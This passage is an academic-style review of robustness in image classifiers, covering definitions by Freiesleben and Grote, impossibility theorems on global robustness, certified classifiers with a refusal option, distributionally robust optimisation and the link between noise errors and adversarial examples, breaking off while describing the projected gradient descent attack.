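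Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations for why the field is fragmented. They accept the explanation that people need robustness for different purposes. For example, a maker of self-driving cars worries about attacks, while an epidemiologist who predicts the spread of a virus worries that people will change their behaviour in response to the prediction. Freiesleben and Grote reject the idea that "robustness" is an umbrella word for unrelated things, because one definition fits so many of them. They also reject the idea that an existing concept, such as generalization, extrapolation or uncertainty, could replace robustness.

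Generalization usually means low error on new data from the training distribution, which clean accuracy estimates. This guarantee holds only if the distribution doesn't change. Freiesleben and Grote consider generalization necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Their formula doesn't require it, however, so a classifier that gets 5% of signs right in all weathers satisfies the formula. They reply that such a model has more serious problems than robustness.

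"Out-of-distribution generalization" is a closer alternative to "robustness." They object that the phrase doesn't specify which new distributions count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and that it covers only performance. The phrase is vague, but stating the distributions and the acceptable drop would fix that. The two terms would then mean much the same thing for performance under distribution shift.

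Their case is better for the other two concepts, extrapolation and uncertainty estimation. Extrapolation assumes that the rule connecting inputs to labels stays fixed, but that rule can change. Loss of smell was a clear sign of Covid-19 in 2020 but became less common with later variants, so the same symptoms came to support a different diagnosis. Uncertainty estimates weight each scenario by its likelihood, whereas the definition of robustness weights every scenario in the domain equally. A very unlikely disaster is therefore enough to make a model non-robust, even though it barely affects the expected loss.

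### Where a change enters the picture

Drenkow and colleagues propose a different common framework, a causal model of how an image is produced. The task determines which things in a scene matter, such as street signs. They call these the concepts and everything else the environment, which includes weather, lighting and objects that hide or distract from the signs. A sensor captures the scene and adds noise, blur or lens distortion. A rendering step, such as compression, may then alter the image. The final image and the task together determine the correct label.

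Each of these variables has a probability distribution. In a corruption, the environment, sensor or rendering takes a value from the tail of its original distribution, where the probability is below some small threshold, such as snow in Florida. To test for this, testers replace the usual weather distribution with one that favours snow and leave the signs unchanged, although Florida's real weather distribution remains the same. In a distribution shift, such as a move to another country, the real distributions change.

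Most attacks intervene on the finished image by altering its pixel values. The sticker is an exception, because Drenkow and colleagues treat physical patches as changes to the environment. They treat snow the same way, so the point at which a change enters doesn't distinguish the sticker from snow. The sticker differs because it was computed from the classifier's weights, but the causal model has no variable for the classifier. If one were added, with an arrow from the weights to the sticker, the distribution of stickers would change every time the network was retrained.

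### A form with blanks

One objection is that this definition is so general that it classifies the kinds of robustness without unifying them. It also fits a person's immune system and a coffee machine, the examples Freiesleben and Grote use to introduce it. It doesn't show how to make a classifier cope with snow, and it gives no reason to expect that a network robust to snow is also robust to stickers. Each kind of robustness still needs its own test, whether that is a search for the worst sticker, a set of snowy pictures or a collection of foreign signs.

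Freiesleben and Grote can reply that they promise only a common language, which is a modest promise but does help catch mistakes. Having to name the modifier would have exposed a mismatch in the work of Tocchetti and colleagues, who define robustness in terms of weights but survey changed inputs. Making models robust in practice is still a process of trial and error, according to Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning*, because distributions can change in many ways and for many reasons. The shared form shows that the kinds of robustness have something in common, but it takes experiments to find out whether they share causes or remedies.

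Someone also has to choose the domain and the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote leave this to the user and the context, since no model can do well on every distribution. According to Grote and colleagues, the domain depends on what one can reasonably expect in the context, and the tolerance depends on how serious errors are. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) formalizes the same idea. The practitioner chooses a "threat function" that scores every possible change to an input, and all changes that score below a threshold count as permitted. This makes the choice explicit but doesn't constrain it. A carmaker whose sign reader loses 17 points in Austria can set the tolerance at 20 and advertise the product as robust. An attacker can also use a change that the carmaker left out of the domain.

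The causal model also requires probabilities that nobody can know in most situations, as Drenkow and colleagues concede. They suggest checking assumptions against records of the time, the place and the camera's calibration. A tester can measure a loss of accuracy without these probabilities, because adding snow to an existing picture sets one variable by hand. But the probabilities matter for judging how rare the snow is, and therefore whether it belongs to the tail of the existing distribution or to a new one.

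Another objection is that the definition shouldn't involve causes, because a classifier is a mathematical function and a picture no more causes a label than 2 + 2 causes 4. Freiesleben and Grote answer that models run on physical machines, on which testers experiment, and that one can describe even a pure function causally, if clumsily. The objection seems right for a small change to one picture. If the target is the label, the domain is the nearby pictures and the tolerance is zero, the definition reduces to local robustness, and causal terms add nothing. They are useful for snow and borders, where other things tend to change at the same time.

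### A limit on robustness everywhere

In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, Hornischer (2026) gives a proof that covers many kinds of robustness at once, though it concerns a stronger demand. He cites the definition by target and modifier but deliberately doesn't assume any particular definition. He considers behaviours that a model either shows or doesn't show on an input, such as outputting "Stop". The model shows a behaviour robustly on a picture if it also shows it on all relevantly similar pictures. The behaviour is globally robust if the model shows it robustly on every picture where it shows it at all. Only realistic pictures count, not random patterns of pixels.

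In the simpler of his two theorems, "relevantly similar" means closer than some fixed distance $\epsilon$. He assumes that the realistic pictures are connected, meaning that any one can be continuously changed into any other while staying realistic throughout. It follows that a globally robust behaviour is trivial, in the sense that the model shows it on every picture or on none.

Fog can create such a path. Suppose a camera photographs a Stop sign in fog that thickens until the picture is plain grey, then thins to reveal a Speed Limit 45 sign. The fog blends every pixel evenly towards grey, in 40 equal steps into the fog and 40 out of it. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel changes by more than 0.025 in one step, which is within an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Assume also that the output "Stop" is globally robust at that limit.

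1. The classifier outputs "Stop" on picture 0, the clear Stop sign.
2. By assumption it does so robustly, so it also outputs "Stop" on picture 1, which is closer than the limit.
3. The same reasoning applies to picture 1, so picture 2 gets "Stop" as well.
4. After 80 steps the classifier outputs "Stop" on a clear Speed Limit 45 sign.

The general proof works the same way, because one can cut any such path into finitely many steps shorter than $\epsilon$. Hornischer notes that the proof resembles an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, though the feeling hardly changes from one millisecond to the next.

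The argument needs only a chain of similar cases, so it also covers changes other than small changes to pixels, and the cases can even be whole situations of use. If we replace German signs in the German-trained network's test with Austrian ones, one percent of the test at a time, its accuracy falls steadily from 98.85% to 82.03%. It is just above 90% when 52% of the signs are Austrian and just below when 53% are, so "at least 90% right" is not robust to a one-point change in the mix. This example makes the theorem less alarming, because a small change can cross any pass mark when the accuracy is close to it. The theorem doesn't apply to Freiesleben and Grote's own definition, which compares every case with one starting point and doesn't require stability from each case to the next.

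### The four principles

Hornischer's main theorem needs neither a distance nor a connected set of pictures. It concerns trustworthy behaviours, a term that he deliberately leaves undefined except for some principles that seem hard to refuse. For the output "Stop" they read:

- **Factivity:** if the classifier robustly outputs "Stop" on a picture, it outputs "Stop" on that picture.
- **Robustness:** if outputting "Stop" is trustworthy, the classifier does it robustly wherever it does it.
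- **Countermodels:** if outputting "Stop" is trustworthy and the classifier doesn't do it on some picture, then there is a picture on which it robustly doesn't. An entirely black picture might serve.
- **Moore-closure:** if outputting "Stop" is trustworthy, so is being impossible to trick into it. On a given picture this means that the classifier either outputs "Stop" already or robustly doesn't.

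Together they rule out decision boundaries. Suppose a picture lies at such a boundary, so the classifier doesn't output "Stop" on it but does on a similar picture. The classifier can then be tricked on the first picture. By Moore-closure, being impossible to trick is a trustworthy property, and the first picture lacks it. Countermodels then guarantees a picture $s$ on which this property is robustly absent, meaning that the classifier can be tricked on $s$ and on everything similar to $s$. The classifier doesn't output "Stop" wherever it can be tricked, so nothing similar to $s$ gets "Stop". But being tricked on $s$ requires a similar picture that does get "Stop", which is a contradiction. The proof adapts Fitch's paradox, an argument from 1963 that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known.

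All four principles hold if $\epsilon$ is fixed and "trustworthy" is defined as "globally robust". This creates clusters of pictures linked by steps shorter than $\epsilon$, and a trustworthy behaviour is the same throughout each cluster. This is harmless if Stop signs form one cluster far from everything else. Hornischer points out that many tasks have no such gap between classes, and the fog example suggests that reading street signs is one of them.

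He considers two weaker notions. In non-uniform robustness, every picture has some safe distance, but the distance may shrink towards zero near a boundary. Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, build a logic on the same idea, in which a classification is robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point. Boundaries can now exist, but Countermodels fails instead. The notion is also very weak. Typical networks are continuous functions, so if one outputs "Stop" whenever its score exceeds 0.9, any picture close enough to one that scores above 0.9 will also score above 0.9. Every such classifier is therefore robust in its "Stop" outputs, however badly it was trained. In practice, the safe distance may be too small to include any other picture. If a pixel has 256 levels, different pictures are at least 1/255 apart in $L_\infty$ distance.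 Requiring a minimum safe distance would bring back the original problem.

Probabilistic robustness requires the behaviour to appear often enough, say in more than 70% of draws, when similar pictures are drawn at random, with closer ones more likely. This definition also permits boundaries if one gives up Countermodels, and it doesn't make every classifier robust. Hornischer finds it the most promising of the three but leaves its merits open. It is a sensible standard for noise but a poor one for attacks, because a classifier can pass even if nearly 30% of the pictures drawn fool it.

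### A classifier that may refuse

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the fixed distance and change what the classifier has to do. They add a label $\bot$, which means that it gives no answer. A classifier $F$ is globally robust in their sense if, for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\|x_1-x_2\|\le\epsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x_1)=F(x_2)\ \text{ or }\ F(x_1)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x_2)=\bot.$$

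Under Leino and colleagues' definition, two nearby pictures must not get conflicting labels, but one may get a label and the other a refusal. The classifier can therefore output "Stop" for the first pictures, refuse in the thick fog and output "Speed Limit 45" at the end, without a conflict at any single step. This is consistent with Hornischer's theorem, because the output still changes from "Stop" to a refusal at some point, so "Stop" is not robust in his sense. Leino and colleagues' requirement is weaker than Hornischer's, and it is arguably what a driver wants in thick fog.

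They build the refusal into the network as an extra score. A classifier computes a score $y_i$ for each label $i$ and outputs the label $j$ with the highest. Let $K_i$ be an upper bound on how much the score for label $i$ can change per unit of distance between inputs, known as a Lipschitz bound. The refusal gets the score

$$y_\bot=\max_{i\neq j}\big\{y_i+(K_i+K_j)\,\epsilon\big\}.$$

Suppose "Stop" scores 5.0, its closest rival "Speed Limit 45" scores 3.0, and both bounds are 4. For $\epsilon=0.2$ the refusal scores $3.0+8\times0.2=4.6$, so "Stop" wins, and no change within that distance can let the rival overtake it. For $\epsilon=0.3$ the refusal scores 5.4, so the classifier gives no answer. An answer therefore proves that the original classifier is locally robust at that picture. If the refusal score is computed with $\epsilon/2$ instead, the classifier with the refusal option is globally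 robust at $\epsilon$. If two pictures within $\epsilon$ of each other got conflicting answers, their midpoint would be within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and the original classifier would have to give it two labels, which is impossible.

A classifier that always refuses also meets the definition, so the useful figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the model is proved correct for every change within the limit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Leino and colleagues used an $L_2$ limit of 36/255, about 0.14. An ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 85.7% and a certified accuracy of zero. Their network had a clean accuracy of 77.0% without refusals and a certified accuracy of 58.4%, so the refusals withheld correct labels for 18.6% of the pictures. Some refusals were probably unnecessary, since a standard attack reduced accuracy only to 69.2%. The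 check takes little compute because it uses only the scores and bounds computed in advance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) implements this kind of certification in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, so that users can trust the certifier too.

A classifier can also refuse to answer when its confidence is low. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of robustness that take confidence into account. The asymmetric definition requires that whenever the classifier is confident about an input, it gives every nearby input the same label. The symmetric definition requires two nearby inputs to get the same label only if the classifier is confident about both. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "dog" with 95% confidence, and a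 small change turns the answer into "cat" with 60% confidence. At a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric definition but not the symmetric one. Athavale and colleagues favour the symmetric definition for systems that reject answers below the threshold or pass them to a person.

Proving either property for a whole network is hard because the verifier must compare two runs of the network for every pair of nearby inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses global robustness as its main example of such relational problems. Athavale and colleagues improve on a method that could handle 15 ReLU units. Their method handles networks with 500 units and inputs of up to 561 numbers, far fewer than the 3,072 in a small colour picture.

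All these guarantees cover only changes smaller than $\epsilon$. Changing one colour value from its minimum to its maximum is an $L_2$ change of 1, seven times the limit in the CIFAR-10 experiment, and a sticker changes many values. A classifier can therefore be globally robust at that limit and still classify a clean sign as "Stop" and the same sign with a sticker as "Speed Limit 45", without rejecting either image.

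## One mathematical problem behind every kind

An $\epsilon$ limit applies to one picture at a time, but snow and foreign signs are easier to describe as changes to a whole collection of pictures. Distributionally robust optimisation describes attacks this way too. In this framework, the tester always tries to find the model's expected loss under the worst distribution in a stated set, and attacks, corruptions and shifts differ only in which distributions the set contains.

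*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how many newspapers a vendor should order if he knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's method treats probabilities as partly unknown. It lies between assuming one known distribution, which can lead to very poor decisions if that distribution is slightly off, and preparing for the worst single event, which tends to be too cautious.

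### From one distribution to a set

A loss is a number that measures how bad an output is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Its expected value is the error rate, so a clean accuracy of 91% means an expected loss of 0.09. For training, engineers usually prefer a graded loss, such as the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

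With $\theta$ for the network's weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\mathcal{U}$ for the uncertainty set (many papers call it an ambiguity set), the general problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\sup$ means the highest expected loss that any distribution $Q$ in the set can produce or approach. The minimum is taken during training, so testing a finished classifier requires only the supremum.

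If the set contains only the training distribution $P$, the worst distribution is $P$, and the formula gives the ordinary risk $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]$. Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so engineers minimise the average loss over the training pictures. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) call this average the empirical risk in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*.

Now let the set contain every distribution that one can make from $P$ by moving each picture by at most $\epsilon$ and keeping its label. Mathematicians call this an $\infty$-Wasserstein ball. The worst expected loss over it is the adversarial risk:

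$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\epsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

The proof has two steps:

1. Replace each picture with its worst neighbour. No picture has moved by more than $\epsilon$, so the new distribution belongs to the set, and the left side is at least as large as the right.
2. Every distribution in the set comes from pairing each picture with one at most $\epsilon$ away, and no such neighbour has a higher loss than the worst one. The left side therefore can't exceed the right.

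With the 0-or-1 loss, the right side is one minus robust accuracy. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves the equality for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Some such condition is necessary because published definitions of adversarial risk differ in their details. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), Pydi and Jog work out when these definitions agree.

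A corruption benchmark replaces the supremum with Hendrycks and Dietterich's average over corruptions, which is an ordinary risk under the mixture of all the corrupted distributions.

In the earlier example of four pictures and three possible changes, the accuracy depends on the set. The average accuracy of 75% comes from a set with one member, the mixture of all three changes. The worst-change accuracy of 50% comes from a set with three members, one for each change. The robust accuracy of 25% comes from a set with 81 members, because each of the four pictures can undergo any of the three changes and $3^4=81$.

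### What each set leaves out

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) works with three standard families of uncertainty set, Wasserstein, $\phi$-divergence and moment sets, and with combinations of them. They permit very different changes:

| Uncertainty set | What may differ from the training data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\infty$-Wasserstein ball | Every picture, by at most $\epsilon$ | Faint tampering with every image file |
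| 1-Wasserstein ball | Any picture, if the average movement stays within a limit | A few heavily altered pictures among many intact ones |
| $\phi$-divergence ball | How often each picture occurs | More snow, fewer Stop signs |
| Moment set | Everything except, for instance, the mean and variance | Any pictures with the same average brightness and contrast |

The best-known $\phi$-divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If snow appears in one street picture in 1,000 at home and in one in two in another region, the divergence between the two mixtures is

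$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.999}\approx 2.76.$$

The snowy region is therefore inside a ball of radius 3 around the home distribution but outside one of radius 2. But as Kuhn and colleagues point out, no distribution in a KL ball can produce an input that the reference distribution rules out. If the reference is a set of German training pictures, no distribution in the ball can produce an Austrian sign, however large the radius. Moment sets have the opposite fault of always including implausible distributions, because very different distributions can share a mean and variance.

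A limit on average movement is looser than a limit on each picture. If the average may be 0.05, one picture in ten can move by 0.5 while the others stay put. Even so, a model's error under attack puts a ceiling on its error under such a shift. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that if pictures move by $\mu$ on average, then for any radius $R$

$$\text{error after the shift}\ \le\ \text{error under attacks of size } R\ +\ \frac{\mu}{R}.$$

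If a shift moves pictures by $\mu$ on average, the share that moves by more than $R$ can't exceed $\mu/R$, or the average would be higher than $\mu$. The other pictures move no further than an attack of size $R$ could move them. A classifier with 10% error under attacks of size 0.5 thus has at most 14% error after any shift that moves pictures by 0.02 on average, because at most 4% of them move by more than 0.5.

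This links two kinds of robustness, but it only helps with small shifts. Redrawing a sign might change 100 of a picture's numbers by 0.5 each, which is an $L_2$ distance of 5. With $R=0.5$, the bound is then over 1,000%, which is too large to be useful. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) has a similar limit. It extends a guarantee from attacks to corruptions and other shifts, but only if the test distribution stays within certain bounds of the original.

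### Between the average and the worst case

Take one picture and five equally likely changes to it, with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 4.0. The average is 1.0 and the worst is 4.0. Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case* (2021), argue that most people want something in the middle. They raise each loss to a power $q$, take the average, and undo the power:

$$\|\ell\|_q=\Big(\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\ell(f(x+\delta),y)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}$$

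For $q=2$ the average of the squares is 3.268, and its square root is 1.81. A larger $q$ gives the high losses more influence:

| $q$ | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | $\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the five losses | 1.00 | 1.81 | 3.41 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

Because random sampling tends to miss rare harmful changes, Rice and colleagues use a sampler that starts with random changes and gradually favours those with high losses. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 0.03 in $L_\infty$ norm, random sampling put the value for $q=1{,}000$ at 1.2, and their sampler put it at 5.0. They compared this network with one trained on randomly changed pictures and one that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on pictures that an attack has altered:

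| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1{,}000$ | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The network trained on random changes has the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$, and the adversarially trained network has the lowest loss at $q=100$ and above. The choice of $q$ therefore determines which network is rated more robust, but it is hard to say what a $q$ of 10 or 100 would mean in practice to a carmaker.

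Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) make that complaint in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They use a setting that is easier to interpret, the share $\rho$ of changes that a tester is willing to ignore. Their measure is the lowest value that at most a share $\rho$ of the losses exceed. With $\rho=25\%$, the tester can ignore the worst of the five changes (20% of them), and the measure is 0.5. With $\rho=10\%$, the tester can't ignore any, and the measure is 4.0. If the worst loss were 4,000 instead of 4, the measure at 25% would still be 0.5.

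This measure is awkward to minimise, so Robey and colleagues train on the average of the worst 25% instead. That includes all of the worst change and a small part of the next one:

$$\frac{0.20\times4.0+0.05\times0.5}{0.25}=3.3$$

The tail average fits the general problem exactly. It is the worst expected loss when the changes may occur in new proportions but none may become more than four times as common. The worst case gives 80% of the weight to the loss of 4.0 and 20% to the loss of 0.5, which again makes 3.3. The measure that ignores a share of the losses, one of the main proposals for a middle ground, does not fit the general problem because no single set of proportions reproduces it for every list of losses.

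On CIFAR-10, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, Robey and colleagues measured three kinds of accuracy, in per cent:

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Right under at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 79.17 |
| Adversarial (a standard version) | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.32 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 0.71 | 88.55 |

Their method loses almost no clean accuracy and does best against random changes, but it fails against an attacker as badly as ordinary training does. Lowering $\rho$ improves accuracy under attack but reduces clean accuracy.

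Their theory helps explain why the protection reduces accuracy so little. For two round clouds of data in $d$ dimensions, they prove that ignoring any fixed share of changes, however small, brings the best achievable error to within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best clean error. If the classifier has to withstand every change, the gap remains. When $d$ is large, a random change points almost entirely along the boundary between the two classes. In a picture of 3,072 numbers, only about 1/55 of a random change's length typically points in any one chosen direction, such as straight towards the boundary. Withstanding 99% of random changes is therefore a far weaker requirement than withstanding all of them.

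### How much change a model can take

All these measures need the size of the permitted change in advance. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, turn the problem round. The tester states how much loss is acceptable, and the stability of the model is the size of the smallest shift that makes the loss exceed it. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, extend this to shifts that both move inputs and change how often they occur. In simplified notation, they compute

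$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\theta_1\,w\,\|x'-x\|_2^2+\theta_2\,(w\ln w-w+1)\big]\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[w\,\ell(f(x'),y)\big]\ge r .$$

The shift moves each input $x$ to $x'$ and gives it a new weight $w$. A weight of 1 means no change, and the weights must average 1. The parameter $\theta_1$ sets the penalty for moving inputs, $\theta_2$ sets the penalty for reweighting them, and $r$ is the loss that the shift must reach. An infinite $\theta_1$ rules out movement, and an infinite $\theta_2$ rules out reweighting.

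The choice of loss matters too. Suppose inputs can't move and the loss is 0 or 1. The cheapest shift then gives more weight to the inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. To raise a 1% error rate to 30% costs

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.01}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.99}\approx0.78$$

times $\theta_2$. The result depends only on the original error rate, so any two classifiers with the same clean accuracy get the same score. To tell them apart, the tester needs a graded loss or has to let the inputs move.

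Blanchet and colleagues used a graded loss to test small neural networks that predict whether a Californian earns more than \$50,000. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training and a method that gives extra weight to cases with high losses. Networks trained with either of the last two methods were clearly more stable than those trained the ordinary way. Adversarial training did best when moving inputs carried a small penalty, and the reweighting method did best when reweighting carried a small penalty. The same pattern appeared in data on health insurance and on deaths from Covid-19.

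The shift can also be restricted to one feature. The income models were sensitive to the feature "American Indian", and one network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training on that feature alone raised accuracy for this group more than adversarial training on all the racial features did.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes stability as more intuitive than a worst case over a set, because it doesn't require choosing the set's size. A model's maker probably does know better what error rate is tolerable than how large a KL divergence to expect. But the tester still has to set the two penalties, and in the income experiment that choice determined which training method performed better.

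### Attacks as a consequence of errors in noise

A shared formula doesn't show that a model's results under one set predict its results under another, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that they do in one important case. They say that if a classifier makes even a few errors on noisy pictures, we should expect adversarial examples close to the clean pictures.

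The argument starts with a flat boundary between right and wrong answers. Suppose we add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$ to every pixel value in an image, and 1% of the noisy versions get a wrong label.

1. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it.
2. This part is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, however many pixels the picture has.
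3. A normal variable exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the boundary is $2.33\times0.1\approx0.23$ away.

In general, $d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $d$ is the distance to the boundary, $\mu$ is the error rate in noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The whole noise vector is much longer than 0.23, because its length grows with the number of values. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so the typical length is $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx39$. An attacker who puts the whole change in the right direction needs less than a hundredth of that length. Adversarial examples seem surprisingly close only because people compare their distance with the length of random noise.

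Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues add an argument that works for error regions of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, implies that among all regions with a given probability under the noise, a region with a flat boundary is on the whole the farthest from the noisy pictures. So if 1% of the noisy versions are errors, at least half of the noisy versions must lie within 0.23 of an error.

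The theorem concerns noisy pictures, but attackers usually start from clean ones. The noise is about 39 long, and its length varies by only about 0.07. A classifier could fail on exactly the longest 1% of noisy versions, those more than about 38.96 from the clean picture. Most noisy versions would then be within a fraction of a unit of an error, as the theorem requires, but the nearest error to the clean picture would be almost 39 away. Errors in noise therefore don't logically imply adversarial examples near a clean picture unless the classifier's boundaries are roughly flat, which only experiments can establish.

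For each test picture in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that produced 1% errors and used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the noise level and the distance to that error were related roughly as a flat decision boundary predicts. In one ImageNet example, noise made the model label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the distance predicted for one label can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

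If attacks and noise test much the same weakness, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with the corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | Severest fog | Severest loss of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 76.6 | 85.7 |
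| Adversarial | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 44.2 | 55.3 |
| With noise ($\sigma$ up to 0.1) | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 38.0 | 19.4 |

Both methods help a great deal with noise and this kind of blur but seriously reduce accuracy in fog and low contrast, which the averages don't show. Ford and colleagues also report an exception on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where an adversarially trained network withstood small attacks but was 78.2% accurate in noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to turn every pixel black or white, which removes small changes but produces a boundary that is far from flat.

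They conclude that the two research communities are working on essentially the same problem. For noise this is a fair summary, and it has a practical use. Several published defences that later turned out not to stop attacks also brought no improvement in noise, which is far easier to test. For corruptions in general the claim is too strong, as the fog results show. Even the file format can matter. One ImageNet network, trained with noise, was right on 57% of pictures when the researchers added the strongest noise themselves, but on only 10% of the benchmark's published files, in which JPEG compression had slightly altered the noisy pictures. (Other researchers have since tested more widely whether robustness carries over from one kind of change to another.)

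### The trouble with choosing a set

Critics of the general approach complain that it makes models too cautious. The earlier network is right on 99% of clear pictures and 60% of snowy ones, while a second classifier is right on 90% and 85%. If any amount of snow is possible, the worst case is snow in every picture, so the second classifier is the better choice. But in a place where one picture in 1,000 shows snow, choosing it lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The first classifier is the better choice as long as the set allows snow in no more than about 26% of pictures, since $99-39s=90-5s$ at $s\approx0.26$, where $s$ is the fraction of pictures with snow. The choice therefore depends on how much snow the set allows, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

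Kuhn and colleagues offer a partial answer, in which a tester can adjust the radius of a Wasserstein or KL ball and shrink it as data accumulate, until the method becomes ordinary training on the true distribution. This works when the uncertainty comes from having too little data. It doesn't help when a model trained on German signs is used in Austria, because a million more German signs would justify a tiny radius but provide no information about Austrian signs.

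A larger radius isn't a good solution either. Pydi and Jog note that no classifier can have zero adversarial risk unless the classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart. A radius large enough to turn the German sign for trucks with trailers into the Austrian one may also be large enough to turn it into the sign for plain trucks. The classifier would then have to give the same label to pictures that need different ones. Natural shifts change a few meaningful properties by a lot and leave the rest unchanged, which a ball in pixel space can't represent. Blanchet and colleagues cite several studies in which methods designed for distribution shift, including distributionally robust ones, lost considerable performance on real shifts.

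Some researchers respond by giving the set a more realistic shape. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) argues that guarding against the worst case over a Wasserstein region makes predictions too conservative. It describes causal alternatives. Some look for relationships that hold across several training environments, and others guarantee performance only against shifts in mean and variance. This seems the most promising reply, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that sign classifiers trained on many countries do fairly well in a new one. But it requires data from several environments and assumes that future shifts will resemble the differences among them.

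A model may also be unable to do well on every set at once. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) analyses a simplified form of adversarial training on data with a spurious correlation, where a feature goes with the label in training but may not do so later. For example, if most Speed Limit 45 signs in a training set stood in front of trees, a network might learn to rely on the trees. In this simplified setting, whether robustness to attacks reduces robustness to a new distribution depends on how strong the spurious correlation is and how well the features separate the classes. The supporting experiments use artificial, normally distributed data, so they can't show how often this trade-off occurs with real pictures.

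## Attacks as a separate problem with its own tests

Security researchers assume that the attacker acts after engineers have fixed the network's weights, so they reject stored sets of attacked images as a test. They also reject average performance as a measure, because an attacker who finds one sticker that fools the network can print a thousand copies, however rare such stickers were before.

Averaging over attacks misleads in the same way. Suppose three attacks leave a classifier with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 10%. The average is 53%, but an attacker will use the attack that leaves 10%. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) repeats this criticism of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. Its own benchmark assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network completely, and counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack on it fails.

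### Projected gradient descent

Attacks on a known network use the same calculus as training. During training, engineers compute how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and they adjust the weights to reduce it. An attacker leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, and adjusts the picture to increase it. These rates of change form the gradient, $\nabla_x\ell$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack of this kind. For an $L_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ it works as follows:

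1. Start from the clean picture $x$, or from a random point within $\epsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Pull any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
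5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the steps run out.

In symbols, with $x_t$ for the picture after $t$ steps and $y$ for the correct label,

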